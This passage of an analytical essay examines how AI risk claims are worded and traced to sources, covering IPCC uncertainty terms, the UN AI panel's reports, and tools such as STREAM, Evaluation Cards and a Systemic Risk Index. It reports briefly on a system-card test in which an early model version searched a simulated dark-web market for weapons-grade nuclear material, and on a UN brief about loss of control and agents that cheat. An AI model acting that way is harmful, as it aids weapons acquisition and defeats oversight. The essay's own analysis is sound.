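Their finding about AI progress up to 2030 is much weaker. They write that it is "hard to predict" whether abilities will keep improving at the recent pace, and that it is "plausible" that progress could slow or stop, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They give a reason for each possibility, such as a shortage of data or energy for a slowdown. But the three possibilities cover nearly everything that could happen, so someone who sees an 80% chance of a plateau and someone who sees an 80% chance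 of dramatic acceleration could both accept the finding.

Ordinary words can mislead readers even when the evidence is good. In their list of recent developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's figure for o3 is an hour and a half, but at a 50% success rate. "Reliably" presumably means a higher rate, but the list doesn't give it, so a reader who compares the two figures might think that AI had got worse.

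### The climate panel's vocabulary

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a shared vocabulary for uncertainty. They can use it to make two separate judgements about a finding.

The first measure of uncertainty is confidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into a confidence level from very low to very high. A finding based on one excellent study might get only medium confidence because nobody has repeated the study.

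The second is likelihood, which authors state only when they can put a probability on an outcome. Each term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

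A higher likelihood does not always come with higher confidence. A gambler can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but should have little confidence in a stranger's tip that a horse has a 90% chance of winning.

For each important finding, IPCC authors also write a traceable account in the main chapters, explaining what evidence they used and how they judged it. A reader who doubts a sentence in the summary can look up the reasoning there.

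*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how assessment authors reach a shared judgement. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a central bureau selects among them for expertise and for balance between regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors then meet repeatedly and settle differences by argument instead of voting. Bommasani says they use the calibrated terms when they can't agree. In practice they also attach the terms to findings that almost nobody disputes, which lets readers tell the settled findings from the doubtful ones.

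### What would carry over to AI

The confidence scale would be fairly easy to apply to AI risk. For biological weapons, an assessor might have high confidence that recent models help novices answer written virology questions, but low confidence that the models of mid-2025 helped them in a laboratory. The low rating would reflect the laboratory trial's wide margin of error and its later reanalysis. A legislator would learn more from these two ratings than from a statement that the evidence is mixed.

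Assessors would have to be careful when rating agreement, because papers that agree may all rely on tests by the same few companies.

Likelihood is harder to assess. Testers can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Climate scientists also estimate the chance of things that have never happened, but physics and long temperature records constrain their estimates. For many questions about AI, it would be more honest to state a level of confidence without giving a likelihood.

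Calibrated words could also mislead when the harm is extreme. If a group of experts put the chance of extinction at 15%, that outcome would be "unlikely" in the IPCC's vocabulary, and a minister might set the risk aside. The terms describe only probability, so assessors would need to describe the severity of the outcome as well.

A further problem arises when an argument has several steps. Hadshar's argument for existential risk has four. If each has a 66% chance of being true given the ones before it, each is "likely", but the chance that all four are true is

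0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.19,

which makes the conclusion "unlikely". Even if every step has a 90% chance, the conclusion has only a 66% chance. An assessor who rated the steps and left readers to combine them would probably alarm them too much.

AI research also goes out of date much faster than climate research. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematical reasoning test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Even basic facts change between reports. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and in July the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion.

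Shorter publications called Key Updates are meant to keep the international AI safety report current between editions. The first, from October 2025, covered new AI capabilities and their risks. In it, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks, too quickly for a yearly report. The second, a month later, covered safeguards, and Bengio wrote in its foreword that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Both updated the report's first edition, and the second edition followed within three months.

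Assessors could also add a date and the names of the models to each finding, which would take only a few words and keep the finding accurate for longer. For example, "The models of mid-2025 did not clearly help novices in a laboratory" will still be true in 2030, whereas "AI does not help novices in a laboratory" could become false with the next release without anyone recording the change.

### The UN's scientific panel

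The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve for three years and issue a report each year, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and its reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

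The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and expects to publish a full one in 2027. In September it issued a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. In November it issued another, on how countries can build AI capacity, and concluded that they can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the November brief.

The most useful part of the preliminary report is a list of areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on productivity, jobs and the environment, and whether existing AI rules are effective. Few advocates publish such a list, and legislators can use it to check lobbyists' claims.

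The panel's wording is less careful in places. On biological weapons, it writes that "studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered agents. That goes further than the published trials, none of which tested whether people could develop or deploy such an agent. The panel then rightly adds that the extent of this risk is poorly understood.

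The panel compares two studies of AI's effect on jobs. One found that employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The other found effects close to zero in Denmark. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Institutions may explain the difference, but so could differences in the workers studied or the methods used. Later in the report, the panel gives a safer reading, that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

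The 40 members declare their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". No member has to endorse every point. This is reasonable for people from different countries and disciplines, but readers can't tell whether a given sentence had 39 supporters or 25.

Official statements about the report were more forceful than the report itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its summary that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the panel's press release, Ressa said that on the current path "humanity will fail to realize the gains" that AI promises.

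### No estimate of the chance of losing control

The September brief covers the most disputed risk, that people might lose control of AI. On its page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control. This seems the right way to describe a risk with no track record. However, the press release's headline is about loss of control, even though its text calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the break-in.

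Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the apparent neutrality of the UN AI panel's brief. They quote the panel as writing that some experts find human extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" is available. In their view, this serves to justify concern about the models, when OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in would be reason enough to act without relying on a disputed catastrophe.

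The panel is right that courts can hold a company liable for a break-in without settling the odds of extinction, though, as the panel itself notes, liability does less about a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Its sentence about expert disagreement is vague, because it would be true whether the panel's 40 members split evenly or 38 of them thought extinction very improbable. Bommasani and colleagues similarly wrote in the California Report that experts "disagree on the probability" of severe harms. The panel could poll its members anonymously and publish the spread of their answers, which would show how widely they disagree but would not make their estimates reliable.

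Tucker and colleagues also object to words that imply a motive. The panel explains that it uses "goal", "seek" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour. Yet it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of their group. A reader who skipped the explanation would take that as a finding about what the agents wanted. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint about the preliminary report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. He argues that the definition is political even though 40 experts agreed on it.

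### Two assessments with one chair

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap a good deal, though a policymaker who sees them agree may think that two groups reached the same conclusion separately. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report, which the UN panel also cites as a source. Agreement between the two is therefore stronger evidence than a single report, but weaker than agreement between two unconnected teams.

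The UN's AI panel is more clearly independent of governments than the IPCC. UN officials don't review or approve its findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and lets governments soften the text, but it also makes the findings harder for them to dismiss later. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

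### How readers understand the words

A fixed vocabulary helps only if readers understand it as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, gave sentences from climate reports to members of the public in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probability each one conveyed. People tended to choose figures closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word, people's answers moved closer to the IPCC's meaning.

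Anyone who writes about AI risk could easily adopt this remedy where a number exists. A phrase such as "plausible" has no agreed range, so readers have no official meaning to move towards. The participants were not officials, who may read more carefully or have less time.

Another worry is that warnings of catastrophe distract people from harms AI is causing now. Zoe Lofgren made a version of this complaint about SB 1047. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, while others read about AI's immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants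 worried more about immediate harms than catastrophic risks throughout.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry. But reading a few headlines in a survey differs from seeing years of news coverage, and participants give up nothing by expressing concern. A legislature has limited days in session, so a bill on extinction could still displace one on deepfakes even if every member cared about both.

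### Should a conference lead the search for consensus?

Bommasani thinks AI policy lacks a way to form scientific consensus, as distinct from collecting and summarising evidence. He defines consensus as general agreement among experts, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. The International AI Safety Report can identify existing agreement, but its writers already have enough work without trying to build new agreement. He also rules out the international AI summits as a way to form it, because their politics change with governments. At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about threats to humanity as a whole, and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

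Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS take the lead, starting with small pilots. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. The conference already has an online system for reviewing and discussing papers, which people who can't travel could use. He thinks scientists will accept a consensus only if experts take part freely, and policymakers will trust it only if it is free from outside pressure.

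Careful deliberation among thousands of people takes time. Even at a yearly conference, which is much faster than the IPCC, a statement about this summer's models may be out of date by the time participants agree on it.

Independence is a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies help fund NeurIPS, supply many of its attendees and are represented in its leadership. He believes the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That comparison is too hopeful, because organisers can replace a reviewer who has a stake in one paper, but a large part of the field has a stake in whether governments regulate frontier AI.

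The process could also produce false agreement. Although Bommasani says researchers need not agree on everything and praises the IPCC for recording dissent, people under pressure to issue a joint statement can still settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept, as the three "plausible" futures for AI progress show. Consensus, as he defines it, also requires evidence that has built up over time, but he notes that researchers still know very little about what people use AI models for.

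The UN panel has since begun work, and Bommasani himself warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus may split experts. NeurIPS would probably do best with narrow technical questions, such as whether developers can give an open model safeguards that users cannot remove. Legislators would want the answer before making such safeguards compulsory, and AI researchers are the right people to provide it, whereas a question about pathogens would need virologists too.

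## Methods for tracing a risk claim to its source

Few claims about AI risk come with anything like the climate panel's traceable accounts. Most have at most one reference, so a legislator checking a claim has to work out how someone got from the source to the claim. A claim is traceable if a reader can follow each step back to the test, data or judgement it rests on. Writers can do most of the tracing by hand, and several groups have built tools that help with parts of it.

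### Six steps

1. Split the claim into single assertions. "AI helps novices make pathogens, and the danger is growing" contains two, and a source for one may have nothing to do with the other.
2. State the scope of each assertion: which models, which people, which task, and compared with what. "AI" might become "the leading models of mid-2025".
3. Attach the source. This should be the document in which the testers reported the result, with a page or section number. A news story can help someone find that document but cannot replace it.
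4. Record the model's version and the test conditions, such as whether its safeguards were on, which tools it could use and what form the questions took.
5. Grade the support. A source may support the whole assertion, support a narrower one, merely concern the same subject, or contradict the assertion.
6. Date the claim and set a time to review it, such as the release of the developer's next model.

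Grading how well a source supports a claim takes the most judgement. It helps to compare what someone claims with what they tested, as Salaudeen and colleagues advise. Somebody other than the writer should do the grading, because writers tend to find in a source what they expect to find. If the source only partly supports the claim, the writer should narrow the claim until the source fully supports it.

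### A sentence from the California Report

In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of weapons risks had grown since their March 2025 draft. They wrote that Claude Opus 4 had demonstrated capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's o3, including "helping users access dual-use biological knowledge and source nuclear-grade uranium". Dual-use knowledge has both peaceful and harmful uses.

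The phrase contains two claims, one about biology and one about uranium, with a single reference for both. The reference is to Anthropic's long *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and it gives no page number.

The card's section on weapons focuses mainly on biology and includes the planning trial of May 2025. Nuclear material comes up in a different section, where Anthropic describes how readily the model followed harmful instructions. Testers told an early version to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, where people trade anonymously, and to find whatever the user wanted without moralising. The user then asked for weapons-grade nuclear material. The model searched, reported no direct listings, and recommended a seller of unspecified "Special Materials". Uranium appeared only as ore, among the low-grade radioactive goods other sellers offered.

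| | Biological knowledge | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Opus 4 with its safeguards removed | An early version, before Anthropic had finished correcting its training |
| Conditions | People wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon | A simulated market, with instructions to help with any request |
| Result | People with the model wrote better plans than people with only the internet, but all made critical failures | The model searched for weapons-grade material and found no direct listing |
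| Support for the assertion | Supports a narrower one | Concerns the same subject |

The nuclear episode is evidence that an early version of the model was willing to help a buyer find uranium. It doesn't show whether the model could have found any, because the market was simulated and the search failed. Anthropic reports that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples containing harmful instructions. After several corrections, the final model "very rarely" took such actions. When it did, someone had generally given it harmful instructions and written the beginning of its answers.

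A version of the sentence that claims only what Anthropic found would read:

In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for people using only the internet. All the participants made mistakes that would have made their plans fail. In a separate simulation, an early version of the model followed instructions to search for weapons-grade nuclear material and found no direct listing. Anthropic writes that the final model very rarely takes such actions.

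The new version is much longer, but its first half is arguably more persuasive than the original because it includes a comparison group. The broader point about biology still holds, but the reference to uranium has to be removed.

Another slip in the same passage reverses Anthropic's position. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had added safeguards because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", when in fact it could not rule out that they *were* needed.

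The timing may explain why nobody caught these mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues invited comments on their draft until 8 April and received more than 60 responses. Anthropic published the card on 22 May, and the final report followed on 17 June, so commenters on the draft cannot have seen either sentence. California's legislators later cited the report in SB 53, but their cautious finding that "there is concern" about such risks does not depend on the claim about uranium. Anthropic has also revised its card since then, so a citation should now give the version's date as well as a page number.

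### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases to get safety-critical systems certified. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, describes the usual parts: claims, the reasoning that links them, the evidence, and any assumptions that the evidence does not fully support. Suppose a developer used the laboratory trial of novices to justify releasing a new model called M:

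| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offering M online will not significantly help novices to make a known pathogen |
| Argument | Novices with AI models did no better in a laboratory than novices with only the internet |
| Evidence | 4 of 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 without |
| Assumptions | M is no more helpful than the models of mid-2025, and the trial's harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones |
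| Objection | The margin of error allows for a success rate 2.6 times as high with models |

The case fails even though its evidence is accurate, because the trial could have missed a large effect and M is probably more helpful than the older models. A reader might miss both problems in ordinary prose, but here each has its own row. The developer has little reason to fill in the row for objections, so it should be filled in by someone who does not want the model released, or at least does not care whether it is released.

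Moghaddam proposes that AI systems draft such arguments while software applies fixed rules to determine what enters the official record. The software would reject any claim without evidence, unless the writer marks it as an assumption for a person to approve. It would also record which model drafted each part, the prompt and sources it used, and any human edits. These rules would not guarantee that a source supports the claim it is cited for. The uranium assertion would probably have passed, since Bommasani and colleagues cited a genuine, authoritative document for it.

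Mukundan and colleagues suggest a "validity case", which also specifies what happens if the support for a claim fails. An institution might have to narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider its decisions. They were thinking of decisions about individuals, such as hiring, but the idea suits legislation too. A bill's statement of findings could specify the result that would require a committee to review the law.

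### STREAM

Tracing a claim to a test report achieves little if the testers did not write down what they did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test is meant to help assess, how the testers built and scored the test, how they set up the model, the results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting its minimum requirement. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

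One of the standard's sample answers shows how precise a good report can be. A developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill and would call for more testing. A high score is weaker evidence because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work.

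*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. At most 23 criteria can apply to a single test, because some are alternatives, such as grading by people and grading by software. At least one report met 16 of the 23 in full or in part. No report gave a sample question or full details of how the testers had prompted the model, and none stated what result would overturn its conclusions. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23.

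OpenAI's o3 report shows why the version of a test matters. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question has one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, where a model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Opposing campaigners could therefore cite real results to argue either that virology skills had stopped improving or that they had improved a good deal. OpenAI could not have flagged the difference, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report.

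Reed and colleagues run into the same problem when they add experts' scores to Google's chart. They set Gemini's score on the easier virology format beside the experts' score on the harder one. They disclose the mismatch under the chart, so a careful reader can discount that comparison.

The first version of STREAM is for benchmarks, so it does not cover other parts of a system card, such as the planning trial and the nuclear shopping episode. It also applies only to how tests are reported. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

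### Evaluation Cards

A policymaker often starts with only a score quoted in a speech or an article, without the document it came from. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, are online records that gather what different organisations have published about a model or benchmark. The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations.

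Tracing a score means identifying the family of benchmarks, the specific benchmark, the subset of its questions and the scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone who repeats the sentence without those details makes a much broader claim.

The cards also show whether an outsider could rerun the test, how much documentation exists, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for. The limit on the length of a model's answers is missing for 95.6% of results. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the settings needed to rerun the test, and developers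 supplied none. Some of these gaps may come from how the project collects results, since a setting that a developer mentions only in a PDF could be missing from the database.

In 51.9% of the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than 5%. That is a good reason to ask for a second source, although the 5% threshold does not account for random variation between runs.

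Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who build, run or use evaluations, from nine organisations. All the policy specialists raised the question of who had run a test, while nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether someone else could repeat it. The cards therefore have a plain-language view and a research view of the same record. One policy specialist said of the time saved, "it's huge". (The abstract gives the number of interviews as ten, and it also gives a slightly different total for the results. Even specialists in documentation make such slips.)

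The EvalEval Coalition's guide to its own cards, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, gives examples of what officials can responsibly write. They can state what share of a model's results came from independent evaluators as of a certain date, or that the collection contains no safety evaluations of the model, but not that a model is the safest, because the cards do not rank models. The guide goes too far in advising readers to treat an undisclosed detail as a claim that someone intentionally did not make, since the testers may have forgotten to include it.

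### The Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, grades models and companies from A+ to F- and lets readers trace each grade to the tests behind it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, where a higher score means safer behaviour. It sorts the benchmarks into the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

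Developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks, so the index counts only responses to altered items. The software alters each item in four ways, for example by rephrasing it or asking the model to reconsider its answer. It also places the request inside a simulated job with instructions, documents and a conversation history.

A reader can average a model's scores across all these conditions, or take the worst case by averaging only the lowest score for each item. Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower.

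Some fall is almost inevitable, because the lowest of several scores cannot be higher than their average. The size of the fall depends on how scattered the failures are. Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of items under each of the five conditions. If it fails on the same 10% of items every time, both views give 90%. If its failures are independent, it responds safely under all five conditions on only

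0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

of the items, and its score falls by 31 points. The worst-case score is therefore useful for judging how a model would withstand someone who keeps rewording a request, but it does not measure how often the model behaves badly.

Models with similar average scores can respond very differently to such persistence. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72, but Gemma's worst-case score was 50 and Llama's was 36.

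The worst-case rule also magnifies errors in the index. A human checker compared 96 altered requests with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but for manipulation, only half of the rephrased requests did. If a rewritten request no longer tests the original harm, the model's response to it can still set the score for the whole item.

Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade many of the answers. Their agreement with human graders scored 0.78 and 0.79, close to the 0.82 between humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is reassuring, but the sample had only about 95 responses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the two graders, also received the best grades. The agreement figures are broken down by kind of risk rather than by company, so they cannot show whether a grader favours its own developer.

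Readers can also choose how much a model's general ability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is a measure of ability out of 100 and *w* is the weight on ability, the final score is

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

A model with a safety score of 80 and an ability of 60 gets a grade of 80 when the weight is zero and about 57 when the weight is one half. Anyone who quotes a grade from the index therefore has to record the settings as well as the date.

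Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about the dashboard. Twenty felt they understood what the score represented, but only ten felt they understood what it did not. A link to the evidence does not solve that problem, because a reader who thinks a B+ means "safe" has no reason to click it.

### Rules for safety research

Many risk claims trace back to a research paper rather than a system card. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for such papers, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. It argues that most AI research reports average performance, whereas a safety claim is about failures that must not happen, and a few rare failures can matter more than a 99.9% success rate. The evidence should therefore be stronger when the possible harm is more severe.

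The code comes with a scoring guide, measures against gaming and a four-level disclosure scheme much like the tiers proposed for NeurIPS papers. It is meant to let outsiders inspect and dispute the research, and would not certify any AI system as safe.

In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The last figure partly reflects timing, because other teams normally replicate a result after it is published, although a paper could still cite an outside audit. A better study would search for later replications. Navaie also coded all the papers alone, and plans a larger study with a second coder.

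Researchers may hesitate to adopt such a code alone, because the extra work would put them behind competitors who ignore it. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that institutions would have to solve.

### What can still go wrong

Tracing a claim to its source catches mistakes in repeating a result, but catching a mistake in the result itself requires examining the underlying data. The laboratory trial's count of people who had chosen the right components was in the original analysis, so anyone tracing the count would have found it there. Rodriguez and colleagues discovered that it was misleading only by reading the participants' notebooks.

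Detailed records also favour organisations that can afford to produce them. Reed and colleagues chose reports from three of the richest developers because those were among the most detailed, and some other companies had published too little to assess. An official who treats detail as a sign of truth would trust a 100-page system card more than a sound experiment by two academics. To limit the burden, McCaslin and colleagues designed many of STREAM's criteria so that testers can answer them in a few sentences. Public funding for documentation would help small groups more than a longer checklist would.

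Software can check far more citations than people can, but it can also make many mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations do not support their claims, and a checker judges each citation correctly 90% of the time. It will flag 90 of the bad citations and miss 10, but it will also flag 90 of the 900 good ones, so half its warnings will be false. A person still has to read every flagged source before accusing anyone of misusing it, and should also check a sample of those that passed.

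Some sources have to stay private. STREAM lets a developer leave out dangerous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, which then makes a statement about them. A writer can record who saw the evidence, when, and what they checked. The reader can then trace the claim to a named institution but not to the data, so the claim should get a lower grade for support.

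### Tools in use and tools on paper

Safety cases have the longest history of use in official decisions, but in other industries. Real decisions about AI have relied on more ordinary sources. California's legislators cited Bommasani and colleagues, who had cited system cards. Anthropic also relied on the tests in Opus 4's system card when it decided to release the model with stricter safeguards, but this was a company's decision about its own product.

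Anyone can use STREAM, Evaluation Cards and the Systemic Risk Index, but no government seems to have based a decision on them yet. Reuel and colleagues say they are in contact with testing institutes in the United States and Britain. Emmerson and colleagues built their index around the risks in the European code but warn that it does not measure compliance with the law. Navaie's code, Moghaddam's software and the validity case remain proposals.
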